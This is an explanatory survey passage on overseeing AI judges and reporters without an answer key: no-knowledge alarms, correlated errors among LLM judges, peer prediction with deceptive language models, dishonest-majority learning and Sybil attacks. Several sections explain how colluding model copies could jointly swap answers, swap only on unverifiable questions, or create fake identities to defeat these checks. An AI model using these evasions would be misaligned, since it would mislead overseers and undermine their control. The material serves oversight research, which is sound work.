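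These 35 evaluations still include every total score from 0 to 10. Reversing the answer key makes every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right. This turns 34 of the evaluations into one another in pairs and leaves the last, with two correct a's and three correct b's, unchanged.

Without an answer key, a second judge helps with grading only if the two judges disagree. On a test with two labels, exactly one of them is right about each item they disagree on. If they disagree on four of ten items, their scores must add up to between 4 and 16, so they can't both have nine right. If they agree on everything, they have the same score, but it can be anything from 0 to 10.

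### No-knowledge alarms

An overseer can use this logic as an alarm. The overseer sets a minimum accuracy for every judge on every label, then checks whether any possible answer key would allow all the judges to meet it. If none would, at least one judge is below the minimum on at least one label.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tried this on three language models that had marked another model's solutions to 281 arithmetic problems. Mistral Large called 27 solutions incorrect, while GPT-4 Turbo called 234 incorrect and the other 47 correct. Mistral Large could have caught more than half of the incorrect solutions only if there were at most 53 of them. GPT-4 Turbo could have recognized more than half of the correct solutions only if there were at most 93. Those limits add up to 146 solutions, fewer than the actual 281, so at least one of the two models must have failed and the alarm is triggered.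 The answer key shows that both had failed: Mistral Large caught 26 of 237 incorrect solutions, and GPT-4 Turbo recognized 21 of 44 correct ones.

Corrada-Emmanuel's 2025 example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders say which of two chatbot answers is better or call a tie. One grader was the combined vote of the benchmark's authors, which chose the first answer 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other was GPT-4, which chose the first answer 4 times, the second 18 times and a tie 3 times. According to Corrada-Emmanuel, the alarm goes off if graders are required to be more than about 46% accurate on every label.

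The published counts justify the alarm only if the overseer requires more than two-thirds accuracy on every label, so a 70% requirement would justify it but a 50% requirement would not. If the answer key contained 6 firsts, 15 seconds and 4 ties, the authors could have been right on 5, 10 and 4 of them, respectively, and GPT-4 on 4, 15 and 3, so both could have reached at least two-thirds on every label. For both to exceed two-thirds, the key could contain at most 5 firsts, 14 seconds and 4 ties, but that accounts for only 23 of the 25 items.

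If a correct answer key exists for the test and the alarm is computed correctly, the alarm is never false. MT-Bench may not have a correct key, since human experts agree with one another only about 80% of the time. The alarm also doesn't identify the judge at fault because, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) explains in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, a different judge may fail under each possible answer key. Judges who make the same mistakes never set off the alarm, so the absence of an alarm proves little.

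### The assumption that judges beat chance

Two mirror-image accounts differ by one bit, so a single yes/no fact can decide between them. The usual way to decide is to assume that most judges do better than chance. In the three-judge example, average accuracy is 80% on one account and 20% on the other, so this assumption selects the first. With three or more labels, beating chance is not enough, but it is enough to assume that every judge picks the right label more often than any particular wrong one.

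*Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for combining rough labeling rules, states the assumption as an average accuracy p̄ above 1/2. If n independent judges vote on every item, the error rate of the combined answer is then at most exp(−2n(p̄ − ½)²). For 100 judges who average 70%, this bound is about 0.03%. The formula gives the same value for an average of 30%, where the combined answer would almost always be wrong, so the assumption that p̄ is above 1/2 has to come from outside the votes.

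*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) presents a software package with the anchor built in, as a weak prior that each rater chooses the correct class about 60% of the time. This prior is reasonable for the anesthetists and dentists in the paper's examples, but harder to justify for questions on which people share a misconception, or for a panel with a dishonest majority.

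The overseer could also tell which account is right by knowing that A is the rarer class, or by having a few labeled items. Suppose the overseer picks an item on which all three judges voted A, investigates it and finds that it is A. That result is 36 times as likely on the first account as on the second (97.3% against 2.7%). A second such item raises the ratio to 1,296. If the overseer can infer from the votes that some judge is either always right or always wrong, a single labeled item is enough, as Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues note.

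### Labels that say "it is not this"

Sometimes nobody can supply the right answer, but specialists can rule out wrong ones. A cardiologist may not know what illness a patient has but still be sure that it is not heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to measure a system's accuracy from such negative answers, which they call complementary labels.

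Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The overseer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that field. If the specialist says no, one randomly chosen wrong option has been eliminated. A system that answers correctly always avoids the eliminated option. A system that answers incorrectly avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), because it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options and the specialist eliminated one of them at random. If A is the system's accuracy and q is how often it avoids the eliminated option, then

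q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1), and therefore A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a system that avoids the eliminated option 90% of the time is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70% accurate. A system that is always wrong would avoid it only 67% of the time, so negative labels can expose a reversed answer key.

Negative labels carry less information than ordinary ones. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, the overseer needs (1 + (K − 2)/A) × n negative ones, or about 386 instead of 100 when K = 4 and A = 70%. The specialists must also be right and be chosen at random. If they rule out only the options that are easy to exclude, even a poor system will avoid those options, and the formula will overestimate its accuracy.

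### When judges make the same mistakes

These methods depend more on the independence assumption than on the better-than-chance assumption. Suppose a panel has three copies of one judge who is right 60% of the time. The copies always agree, so every agreement rate is 1 and the agreement equations give (2p − 1)² = 1. The estimated accuracy p of each copy is therefore either 100% or 0%, and the better-than-chance assumption selects 100%.

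If judges may share errors in any way, far more than two accounts fit the votes. The overseer can reverse the assumed answer to any set of items and attribute the resulting errors to a mistake the judges shared. With ten items and two labels, all 1,024 possible answer keys fit the votes, so checking one item settles only that item. If judges err independently, checking one item also helps settle the others, because it helps identify which judges to trust.

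Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. A model used as a judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

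More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although the best single model reached 90.5%, and 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model.

A common summary of such dependence is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, this number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could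 never raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors may be differences of interpretation. But on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Dawid and Skene's method did not solve this problem. It raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% on one dataset but lowered it from 72.0% to 70.7% on another.

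Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared older and newer models on 400 pairs of responses, where each judge had to pick the better one:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
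| The same three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six and the five small models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each item barely changed the correlation among the frontier models. Adding the small models to the six frontier models raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own.

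All these studies needed an answer key to measure shared errors. From votes alone, an overseer can't tell whether two judges agree because they are both right or both wrong. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. An average correlation is not enough, because errors concentrated in a few judges can lower it while making the majority less reliable. In tests on eight collections of factual claims, Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labeled examples from each to choose among four voting rules, and selected a plain majority every time.

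## Paying reporters for agreeing with one another

An overseer who pays judges, or trains them by reward, can influence their votes as well as analyze them. Peer prediction pays each reporter according to how well its report predicts another reporter's report, so it needs no answer key. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 for feedback that nobody can verify. They designed it to make honesty an equilibrium, meaning that no reporter can expect to earn more by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

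### Rewarding accurate predictions

Suppose two people visit a restaurant and must each say whether it is noisy. Both find it noisy with probability 40%, both find it quiet with probability 30%, and each of the two ways of disagreeing has probability 15% (numbers from Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016, *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*). This joint distribution of honest answers is called the prior. A visitor who finds the restaurant noisy should expect an honest "yes" from the other with probability 0.40/0.55 = 72.7%, while one who finds it quiet should expect an honest "yes" with probability 0.15/0.45 = 33.3%.

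In the original method, the overseer knows the prior and uses it to turn each report into a prediction. A "yes" becomes a prediction that the other visitor has a 72.7% chance of saying "yes", and a "no" becomes a prediction of 33.3%. The overseer then scores the prediction with a proper scoring rule, such as 1 minus the squared error. If the second visitor is honest, a first visitor who found the restaurant noisy expects to earn 0.80 by saying so and 0.65 by lying. One who found it quiet expects to earn 0.78 by saying so and 0.62 by lying, so honesty is an equilibrium.

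There are other equilibria. If both visitors always say "yes" without listening for noise, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and each earns 0.93, more than the 0.79 that honest visitors earn on average.

### Paying for shared information

Later payment rules remove the reward for always giving the same answer. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, derive several of them from one principle, which is to pay each reporter the mutual information between its answers and another reporter's. If P(x, y) is the probability that the two answer x and y, the mutual information is the sum over all pairs of

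P(x, y) × log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))].

A reporter's expected payment is zero if the two reporters' answers are independent, and it grows as one answer reveals more about the other. A reporter cannot increase it by altering an answer without seeing the other reporter's, so no strategy pays more than honesty, whatever the other reporters do. To calculate the payment, the overseer estimates probabilities from the reporters' answers to many similar questions. The proof assumes infinitely many such questions.

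Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh had proposed a simpler rule in 2013 that needs only three yes/no questions. It pays 1 if two reporters agree on a shared question, and subtracts 1 if the first reporter's answer to a second question matches the other's answer to a third. The honest visitors agree on 70% of restaurants. Their answers about different restaurants match with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5%, so each expects to earn 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195.

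| Behavior | Agreement rule | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.195 | 0.115 |
| Both swap "yes" and "no" | 0.195 | 0.115 |
| Only one swaps | −0.195 | 0.115 |
| One honest, one tosses a coin on half the questions | 0.098 | 0.028 |
| At least one always says "yes" | 0 | 0 |

Both rules pay nothing for always saying "yes", but neither distinguishes honest reporters from reporters who all swap their answers. The joint swap only exchanges the 40% and the 30%, which reorders the terms of the sum, just as label swapping does among noisy judges. The agreement rule relies on honest answers tending to match, so it penalizes a reporter who swaps alone, but jointly swapped answers match just as often as honest ones.

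Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, works with a single question. Each reporter gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. The rule rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than others predicted. If 60% of reporters say "yes" and a randomly chosen reporter predicted 50%, a "yes" earns log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and a "no" earns log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. Reporters earn more by answering honestly because people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do. The proof assumes infinitely many reporters. If all reporters swap "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions, their payments stay the same.

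### Why no payment rule can single out the truth

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that no rule that calculates payments from the reports alone, without knowledge of the prior, can remove this tie. They use the term "permutation strategy" for relabeling one's answers and then reporting "honestly" in the new labels.

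Let Q be the prior for the restaurants, and let πQ be the same prior with "yes" and "no" exchanged. Under πQ, both visitors find a restaurant quiet with probability 40%, and both find it noisy with probability 30%. A scenario consists of a prior and a strategy for the reporters.

1. In one scenario the prior is Q and everyone swaps. In another the prior is πQ and everyone is honest. Both produce two "no" reports with probability 40% and two "yes" reports with probability 30%.
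2. The reporters also have the same expectations about one another's reports in both scenarios. Whatever a reporter could gain by deviating in one, it could gain in the other, so either both scenarios are equilibria or neither is.
3. The payment rule receives the same reports, so the expected total payment W is the same: W(Q, swap) = W(πQ, honest).
4. Now suppose some rule always paid honesty strictly more than swapping, whatever the prior. Then W(Q, honest) > W(Q, swap) and W(πQ, honest) > W(πQ, swap).
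5. Exchanging the labels twice restores the original prior, so by the reasoning of step 3, W(πQ, swap) = W(Q, honest).

Together, these steps give

W(Q, honest) > W(Q, swap) = W(πQ, honest) > W(πQ, swap) = W(Q, honest).

A number can't be greater than itself, so no such rule exists. With more than two labels, the cycle may be longer, but repeating any relabeling eventually restores the original labels. For example, three labels rotated one place at a time return to their original order after three rounds.

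The theorem allows a rule to favor honesty under some priors. For example, a small bonus for every "yes" would favor honesty where 55% of the honest answers are "yes", but it would favor the swap where only 45% are. A second version of the theorem, in the paper on mutual information, lets each reporter use a different relabeling. It applies when the overseer can't assume that the reporters are interchangeable.

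Kong and Schoenebeck also designed a rule that comes close to this limit. It pays each reporter for agreeing with others but pays the group for disagreement, so reporters who collude to say the same thing lower everyone's pay. Under mild assumptions about the prior, reporters earn the same from honesty as from any relabeling of it, and they earn strictly less in every other equilibrium where they all use one strategy.

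### Strong and informed truthfulness

Shnayder and colleagues distinguish two guarantees that a payment rule can offer. Under a strongly truthful rule, honesty pays more than any other pair of strategies, except that it ties when both reporters relabel their answers in the same way. Under an informed-truthful rule, no pair of strategies pays more than honesty, and any pair in which at least one reporter ignores the evidence pays strictly less. Other pairs in which both reporters use the evidence may tie with honesty.

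The weaker guarantee is useful when labels resemble one another. A grader who thinks an essay deserves 1 out of 5 has reason to expect a second grader to give it a 1 or a 2. Under the agreement rule, the two can earn more than honest graders by reporting 1 whenever they think 1 or 2. The rule is strongly truthful if seeing one label makes a peer less likely to report any of the others. Shnayder and colleagues checked this condition on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, and most of the questions with three or more possible grades violated it. Their alternative also pays for pairs of different grades that tend to occur together. It is informed-truthful, so graders can't earn more by merging grades than by reporting honestly.

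### Whether reporters would agree to swap

Kong and Schoenebeck call relabeling "unnatural and risky", since it takes as much effort as honesty and requires close coordination. Shnayder and colleagues add that it brings no gain. Under the agreement rule, a visitor who swaps earns 0.195 if the other visitor swaps too but loses 0.195 otherwise, so swapping is the better choice only if the other is more likely than not to swap. Strangers who review restaurants have little reason to expect that.

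Copies of one model have more reason to expect each other to swap, because they have the same weights. Reasoning that leads one copy to swap will probably lead the others to do the same, even if they can't communicate. Differences in their prompts and random variation in their outputs could still break the coordination.

A full swap doesn't increase the payment, but peer prediction assumes that reporters care only about the payment. A system whose goal is to make the overseer believe something false has another reason to swap. A partial swap can also pay more. Suppose half the questions concern restaurants and half concern dams, with the same probabilities, and all reporters swap only on the dams. They still agree on 70% of shared questions. But half their answers are now "yes", so answers to different questions match only 50% of the time, and the payment rises from 0.195 to 0.200. The agreement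 rule's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that reporters can't sort the questions into kinds.

If the overseer uses the payments as training rewards, the result also depends on how often the model swaps at the start. When each copy swaps independently on a fraction x of the questions, its expected payment under the agreement rule is 0.195 × (1 − 2x)². This is highest at x = 0 and x = 1 and zero at x = ½. Training that raises this expected payment in small steps would therefore make a mostly honest model more honest and a mostly swapping model swap more often.

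### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Their method scores one participant's answer, the source, by how much it helps a separate model, the expert, predict a second participant's answer, the target:

score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 20% before reading the source's answer and 40% after, the source earns log 2 = 0.69. If the source's answer lowers the probability to 10%, the source loses 0.69. When the expert is honest and its probabilities are correct, the average score of honest participants is the mutual information between their answers. Every participant takes a turn as source and as target. In practice, the expert reads a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob, with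 three earlier questions and both students' answers. It then reads a new question with Alice's answer, and the program calculates the probability the expert gives to Bob's actual answer.

The researchers collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law, and had the models answer in free form. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and one copy had instructions to deceive. The expert, SmolLM-135M, had only 135 million parameters. To test whether the scores could restore honesty, the researchers first trained a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without using ground-truth answers. Training on direct ratings of answer quality recovered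 less, even when a model with 7 billion parameters gave the ratings.

Peer prediction also became better at separating honest from deceptive participants as the size gap between participants and expert widened. Direct judging did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked at ratios above 100. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that can't solve a problem has to rely on the source's answer, so an honest source helps it more and a deceptive one misleads it more. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people from ordinary training on human feedback, without being instructed to deceive.

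In a test on individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. The theory does not predict this, because it assumes that the expert's probabilities are correct, which should favor a more capable expert. The correlation between average score and average accuracy across domains also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing the expert by testing candidates on a few tasks with known answers, so in practice the method uses a small amount of ground truth.

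Their theorems cover only participants who deceive on their own. An appendix reports tests in which one, two or three of four Llama participants had instructions to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher than one or two deceivers, and the results with three were mixed. Even then, a deceiver would generally have scored higher if it alone had switched to honesty. Each deceiver was told to give false but convincing answers, but the deceivers had not agreed on which false answers to give, so the experiment tested a dishonest majority and not a coordinated relabeling.

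### Whether the expert's knowledge of language is an anchor

In Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem, "yes" and "no" are arbitrary labels. But a pretrained expert has learned many facts and the ordinary meanings of these words from human text, so it might distinguish a true account from the same account with the two words swapped.

Qiu and colleagues' proof gives no such assurance. It shows that no equilibrium rewards reporters more than honesty does, but a joint relabeling preserves mutual information, so it earns the same reward. In that equilibrium, the expert interprets each answer in its relabeled sense. A real expert with fixed weights might not, but it can still predict well. If two reporters have both swapped "yes" and "no", the expert can take the first one's "no" literally and correctly predict that the second will also say "no". Knowing what the words mean helps it detect a reporter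 who swaps alone. The three earlier pairs of answers in the prompt may also show it which falsehoods the reporters share.

The expert's knowledge of facts can even favor the liars, because the score subtracts the log-probability the expert gave the target's answer before seeing the source's. Suppose the target's answer is true, and the expert gives it a probability of 50% before reading an honest source's answer and 80% after. The source scores log(0.80/0.50) = 0.47. If two liars have agreed on an answer that the expert gives a probability of 5% before reading the first liar's answer and 40% after, the first liar scores log(0.40/0.05) = 2.08.

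Uncoordinated lies are at a disadvantage because most questions have many wrong answers, and an expert can't easily predict one wrong answer from another. That may explain some of the favorable results. But the 7-billion-parameter expert rewarded deceivers once they made up half the group, so its knowledge did not reliably protect against even uncoordinated liars. A direct test would give all participants the same false answer key and compare their scores with those of honest participants.

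### A known prior and spot checks

Knowledge of the prior can break the tie. Under the original rule, honest visitors earn 0.791 on average and visitors who both swap earn 0.787, because the overseer knows that "yes" should be the more common answer. Visitors who always say "yes" earn more than either, but Kong and Schoenebeck cite a later rule for yes/no questions, also with a known prior, under which honesty earns strictly more than any other equilibrium. Knowing the prior helps only if it is asymmetric. If the visitors had a 35% chance of both finding a restaurant noisy and a 35% chance of both finding it quiet, the swap would leave the prior unchanged and no rule could break the tie. The overseer also can't learn the prior from the reports, since swapped reports would give it a swapped prior.

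Spot checks supply ground truth directly. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study students who grade one another's essays while teaching assistants check some of the grades. They note that students can coordinate on features that take no effort to observe, such as an essay's length. If two graders answer "yes" for the longer half of the essays and "no" for the rest, they always agree on a shared essay, and their answers about different essays match half the time. They therefore earn 0.5 under the agreement rule, compared with 0.195 for honest grading. Gao and colleagues prove that when such features exist, no rule based on reports alone can guarantee that honesty pays best, because the overseer can't tell the information it wants from irrelevant information the graders share.

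One remedy is to pay reporters for agreeing with the teaching assistant on checked essays and to use peer prediction for the rest. A simpler one replaces peer prediction with a fixed payment for the unchecked essays. Gao and colleagues found that the simpler scheme makes honesty the best strategy whatever the other reporters do, and that it needs fewer checks than all the applicable peer-prediction schemes they knew of.

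Suppose the teaching assistant's answers are related to a grader's in the same way as the two visitors' answers are to each other, and careful grading takes effort worth 0.03 per essay. On a checked essay, a careful grader agrees with the assistant 70% of the time, and one who always says "yes" agrees 55% of the time. If graders receive fixed pay for unchecked essays, careful grading is worthwhile when the probability of a check is above 0.03/0.15 = 20%. If the agreement rule applies to unchecked essays instead, the checks must also outweigh the extra 0.305 that graders can earn on those essays by coordinating on length. Honest grading is then worth more than this coordination only if the assistant checks at least 66% of the essays.

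Gao and colleagues report that a system with spot checks and fixed pay worked well in a large class over three years. They also describe a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. Teaching assistants check only the top layer, and the scheme uses peer prediction to compare each lower layer with the one above. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, because students in the second layer do best by matching honest students in the first, and the same reasoning applies to each layer below.

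As with a panel of judges, a few checks are enough to show whether all the reporters have swapped their answers. But reporters who swap only on questions that no trusted evaluator can answer would pass every check.

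## Learning when most of the sources may be dishonest

If most sources are dishonest, an overseer can't pick out the honest ones from their reports, because the dishonest ones can form several groups that each imitate the honest one. Methods for grading honest but noisy judges don't help, because liars can coordinate and those methods assume independent errors.

Suppose 100 AI agents have inspected a dam, and the overseer knows only that at least 25 of them are honest and accurate. The agents turn out to form four groups of 25, each with its own account:

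| Question | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the concrete cracked? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Is the spillway blocked? | yes | no | yes | no |
| Has the foundation moved? | yes | no | no | yes |

No account contradicts itself, and the agents split 50 to 50 on every question. Any of the four groups could be the honest one, and the reports would be the same in each case. If the four cases are equally likely, any rule for choosing a group is right one time in four.

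In general, if a fraction α of the sources is honest, the rest can form up to (1 − α)/α = 1/α − 1 groups as large as the honest one. The overseer can still reject any account supported by less than a fraction α of the sources. If only ten agents said that the dam had been demolished, they would be too few to be the honest group.

Assuming an honest majority removes the ambiguity, because two separate groups can't both contain more than half of the sources. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) uses this to find good labelers without any correct answers. Suppose good labelers err on at most 5% of items and bad ones on at least 20%. Two good labelers then disagree on at most 10% of items, while a good and a bad one disagree on at least 15%. The overseer links every pair that disagrees on less than 12.5%, and the largest linked group contains exactly the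 good labelers because they are assumed to be the majority.

### A short list or a small verified set

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, propose two ways to learn without an honest majority. One is list-decodable learning, which they adapt from earlier work on clustering. The overseer returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate to within a chosen error. In the dam example, the list contains the four accounts.

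The same approach works for numerical data, such as measurements whose average the overseer wants to know. False measurements shift the estimate only slightly if they are close to the real ones, while those farther away form separate clusters, each of which adds an entry to the list.

In semi-verified learning, the overseer also has a small set of data known to be genuine and uses it to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues show how to convert each method into the other. About log m verified data points are enough to choose among m candidates. Conversely, an overseer who has no verified points, but has a method that needs k of them, can run it on many random sets of k untrusted points and list the results. If a fraction α of the data is honest, each set is entirely honest with probability αᵏ, so about (1/α)ᵏ sets are likely to include an honest one. For α = 1/4 and k = 3, one set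 in 64 is honest on average, and 192 sets give a 95% chance of including at least one.

### How many verified items are enough

Suppose the list contains m complete accounts. One is correct, and each of the others is wrong on at least a fraction d of the questions. The overseer verifies the answers to k questions chosen at random. A given false account gets them all right with probability at most (1 − d)ᵏ, so the probability that any false account survives is at most (m − 1)(1 − d)ᵏ. To bring this below δ, the overseer needs roughly

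k = ln(m/δ)/d.

With m = 1/α candidates, that is ln(1/(αδ))/d. The exact bound gives these numbers for δ = 5%:

| Honest fraction | Candidates | Verified items if false accounts are wrong on half the questions | If they are wrong on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4 | 6 | 39 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 11 | 73 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 94 |

The number of verified items needed depends mainly on how rarely the false accounts differ from the truth. It depends little on the number of candidates and not at all on the total number of questions. Liars who falsify one answer in a thousand would pass most random checks.

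The overseer can catch such liars by verifying only questions on which the accounts disagree. Each verified answer eliminates at least one account, so the overseer needs at most three answers to narrow four accounts to one. For the dam, two are enough, because every question splits the remaining accounts evenly. If the concrete has cracked and the spillway is clear, group 2 is honest.

### Golden queries

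In crowdsourcing, each labeler usually sees only a few items, so the overseer has no complete accounts to compare. Awasthi and colleagues show how to learn a classification rule from such a crowd when a fraction α of the labelers is perfect and the others may answer in any way. The overseer can also ask an expert who is always right a few questions, called golden queries.

Suppose 25 of 100 labelers are perfect and each item has two possible answers. The perfect labelers always agree, so an answer given by fewer than 25 labelers must be wrong. If at least 25 labelers give each answer, the overseer asks the expert and drops everyone who answered incorrectly. Each query removes at least 25 labelers, so after three such queries only the perfect ones remain.

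This works for any number of items. A labeler who answers honestly for a while and then lies either joins too small a group to matter or causes another split, which leads to another golden query. If 40% of labelers are perfect, one golden query is enough, because it removes at least 40 of every 100 labelers, and the perfect ones then make up at least two-thirds of the rest. The full algorithm needs at most 2/α golden queries and has to leave a margin for error because it estimates each split from a sample of labelers.

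Perfect labelers are rare, and *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) allows honest workers to err on any item with a probability below α/16, where α is the fraction of workers who are honest. If 80% of workers are adversarial, the honest ones may err just under 1.25% of the time, and the number of expert answers needed still doesn't grow with the amount of data. Zeng and Shen also note that a majority can be wrong without being malicious. In one survey, more than 60% of respondents confidently said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg).

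Like spot checks, both methods require an expert who can answer the disputed items.

### When each reviewer answers only a few questions

In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) prove that the number of items an overseer must verify need not grow with the total number of items. In their model there are n yes/no items, and each reviewer judges r of them, chosen at random. A fraction α of the reviewers are good, meaning that they err on each item independently with probability at most p. The other reviewers may coordinate on any answers. If α is greater than 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ and there are roughly nʳ reviewers, the overseer can recover the correct answers to all but a small fraction ε of the items.

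The threshold is easiest to see when good reviewers never err and everyone judges two items, in which case it is 1/4. Suppose the correct answers are "yes" and "no". If exactly a quarter of the reviewers are good, the rest can split evenly among "yes, yes", "no, yes" and "no, no". Each combination then gets 25% of the reports, so the reports contain no information about which one is correct. If more than a quarter are good, the correct combination gets more than 25%. At least one of the others must then get less than 25%, so the overseer can rule it out.

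Ruling out one combination of answers for every pair of items leaves only a few substantially different answer keys. For example, if only "yes, yes" and "no, no" remain for every pair, all the answers are the same, and verifying one item reveals them all. But if the data rule out only "no, no" for each pair, at most one item is a "no", and the overseer may be unable to find it without checking most of the items.

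With ten items per reviewer and no errors, the good fraction can be as low as 1/1,024. If good reviewers err 10% of the time, it must be above about 1/357. The other requirements are much harder to meet. For 1,000 items and three per reviewer, nʳ is a billion reviewers. The constant number of verified items grows in proportion to 2²ʳ/ε. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 100 million for r = 10 and ε = 1%, compared with about 5,000 for a slower method that Meister and Valiant describe.

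### More accurate lists

Dishonest sources can also give false answers that are close to the truth. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem when the honest data points follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the overseer wants to find its center.

If the candidate centers are far apart, there can be only about 1/α of them. Each must be supported by a fraction α of the data, and at least half of that data lies closer to it than to any other candidate. These halves don't overlap, so l candidates account for at least lα/2 of the data, which means l is at most 2/α. This limit doesn't apply to candidates that are near each other, because the same data can support several of them. Earlier algorithms returned a list of about 1/α candidates, but even the closest candidate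 could miss the true center by about √log(1/α).

Chen and colleagues prove that a longer list can achieve any desired error ε. Its length L is about exp(C log²(1/α)/ε²), where C is a constant, and no method can improve on this except by reducing C. The length doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, d. To choose from the list, the overseer needs about (log L)/ε² trusted points, compared with about d/ε² with trusted points alone. With α = 1/4, ε = 1/2 and d = 1,000, that is roughly 30 points instead of 4,000, ignoring constant factors. But the amount of untrusted data the algorithm needs grows very quickly as α and ε shrink.

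### Fake identities

An overseer can't rely on counting supporters if one participant can pose as many. Creating fake identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. An AI system that can run copies of itself could carry one out easily.

Reputation systems try to limit such attacks by scoring identities according to who trusts whom. A scoring rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of trust, so renaming the identities doesn't change their scores. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search rankings, is symmetric. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric rule is safe from Sybil attacks, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts.

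A copying argument shows why:

1. An attacker has a lower score than Ann, a respected user.
2. The attacker creates a fake double of every other user and reproduces all their links, including those to and from the attacker.
3. Exchanging every user with their double now leaves the network unchanged.
4. A symmetric rule must therefore give Ann and her double the same score, so the attacker owns an identity that ranks as high as Ann.

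With three sets of doubles, the honest users would be one of four identical communities, like the honest agents at the dam. According to Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, no symmetric rule is safe even if attackers can add only one identity.

A trusted starting point, or seed, breaks the symmetry, because swapping the users with their doubles would move the seed. One rule, PathRank, ranks identities by their shortest path from the seed, where stronger trust makes a link shorter. Every path from the seed to a fake identity passes through the attacker, so no fake can rank above the attacker. The attacker also can't lower the rank of anyone above it, because their shortest paths don't pass through the attacker.

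Another rule treats links as pipes and scores each identity by how much trust can flow to it from the seed. No fake can score higher than the attacker, but Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that the fakes' total score can grow without limit. For example, an attacker who receives 5 units of trust can create 1,000 fakes with a score of 5 each. If the overseer instead makes all identities share a single flow, the attacker and the fakes together get at most 5 units.

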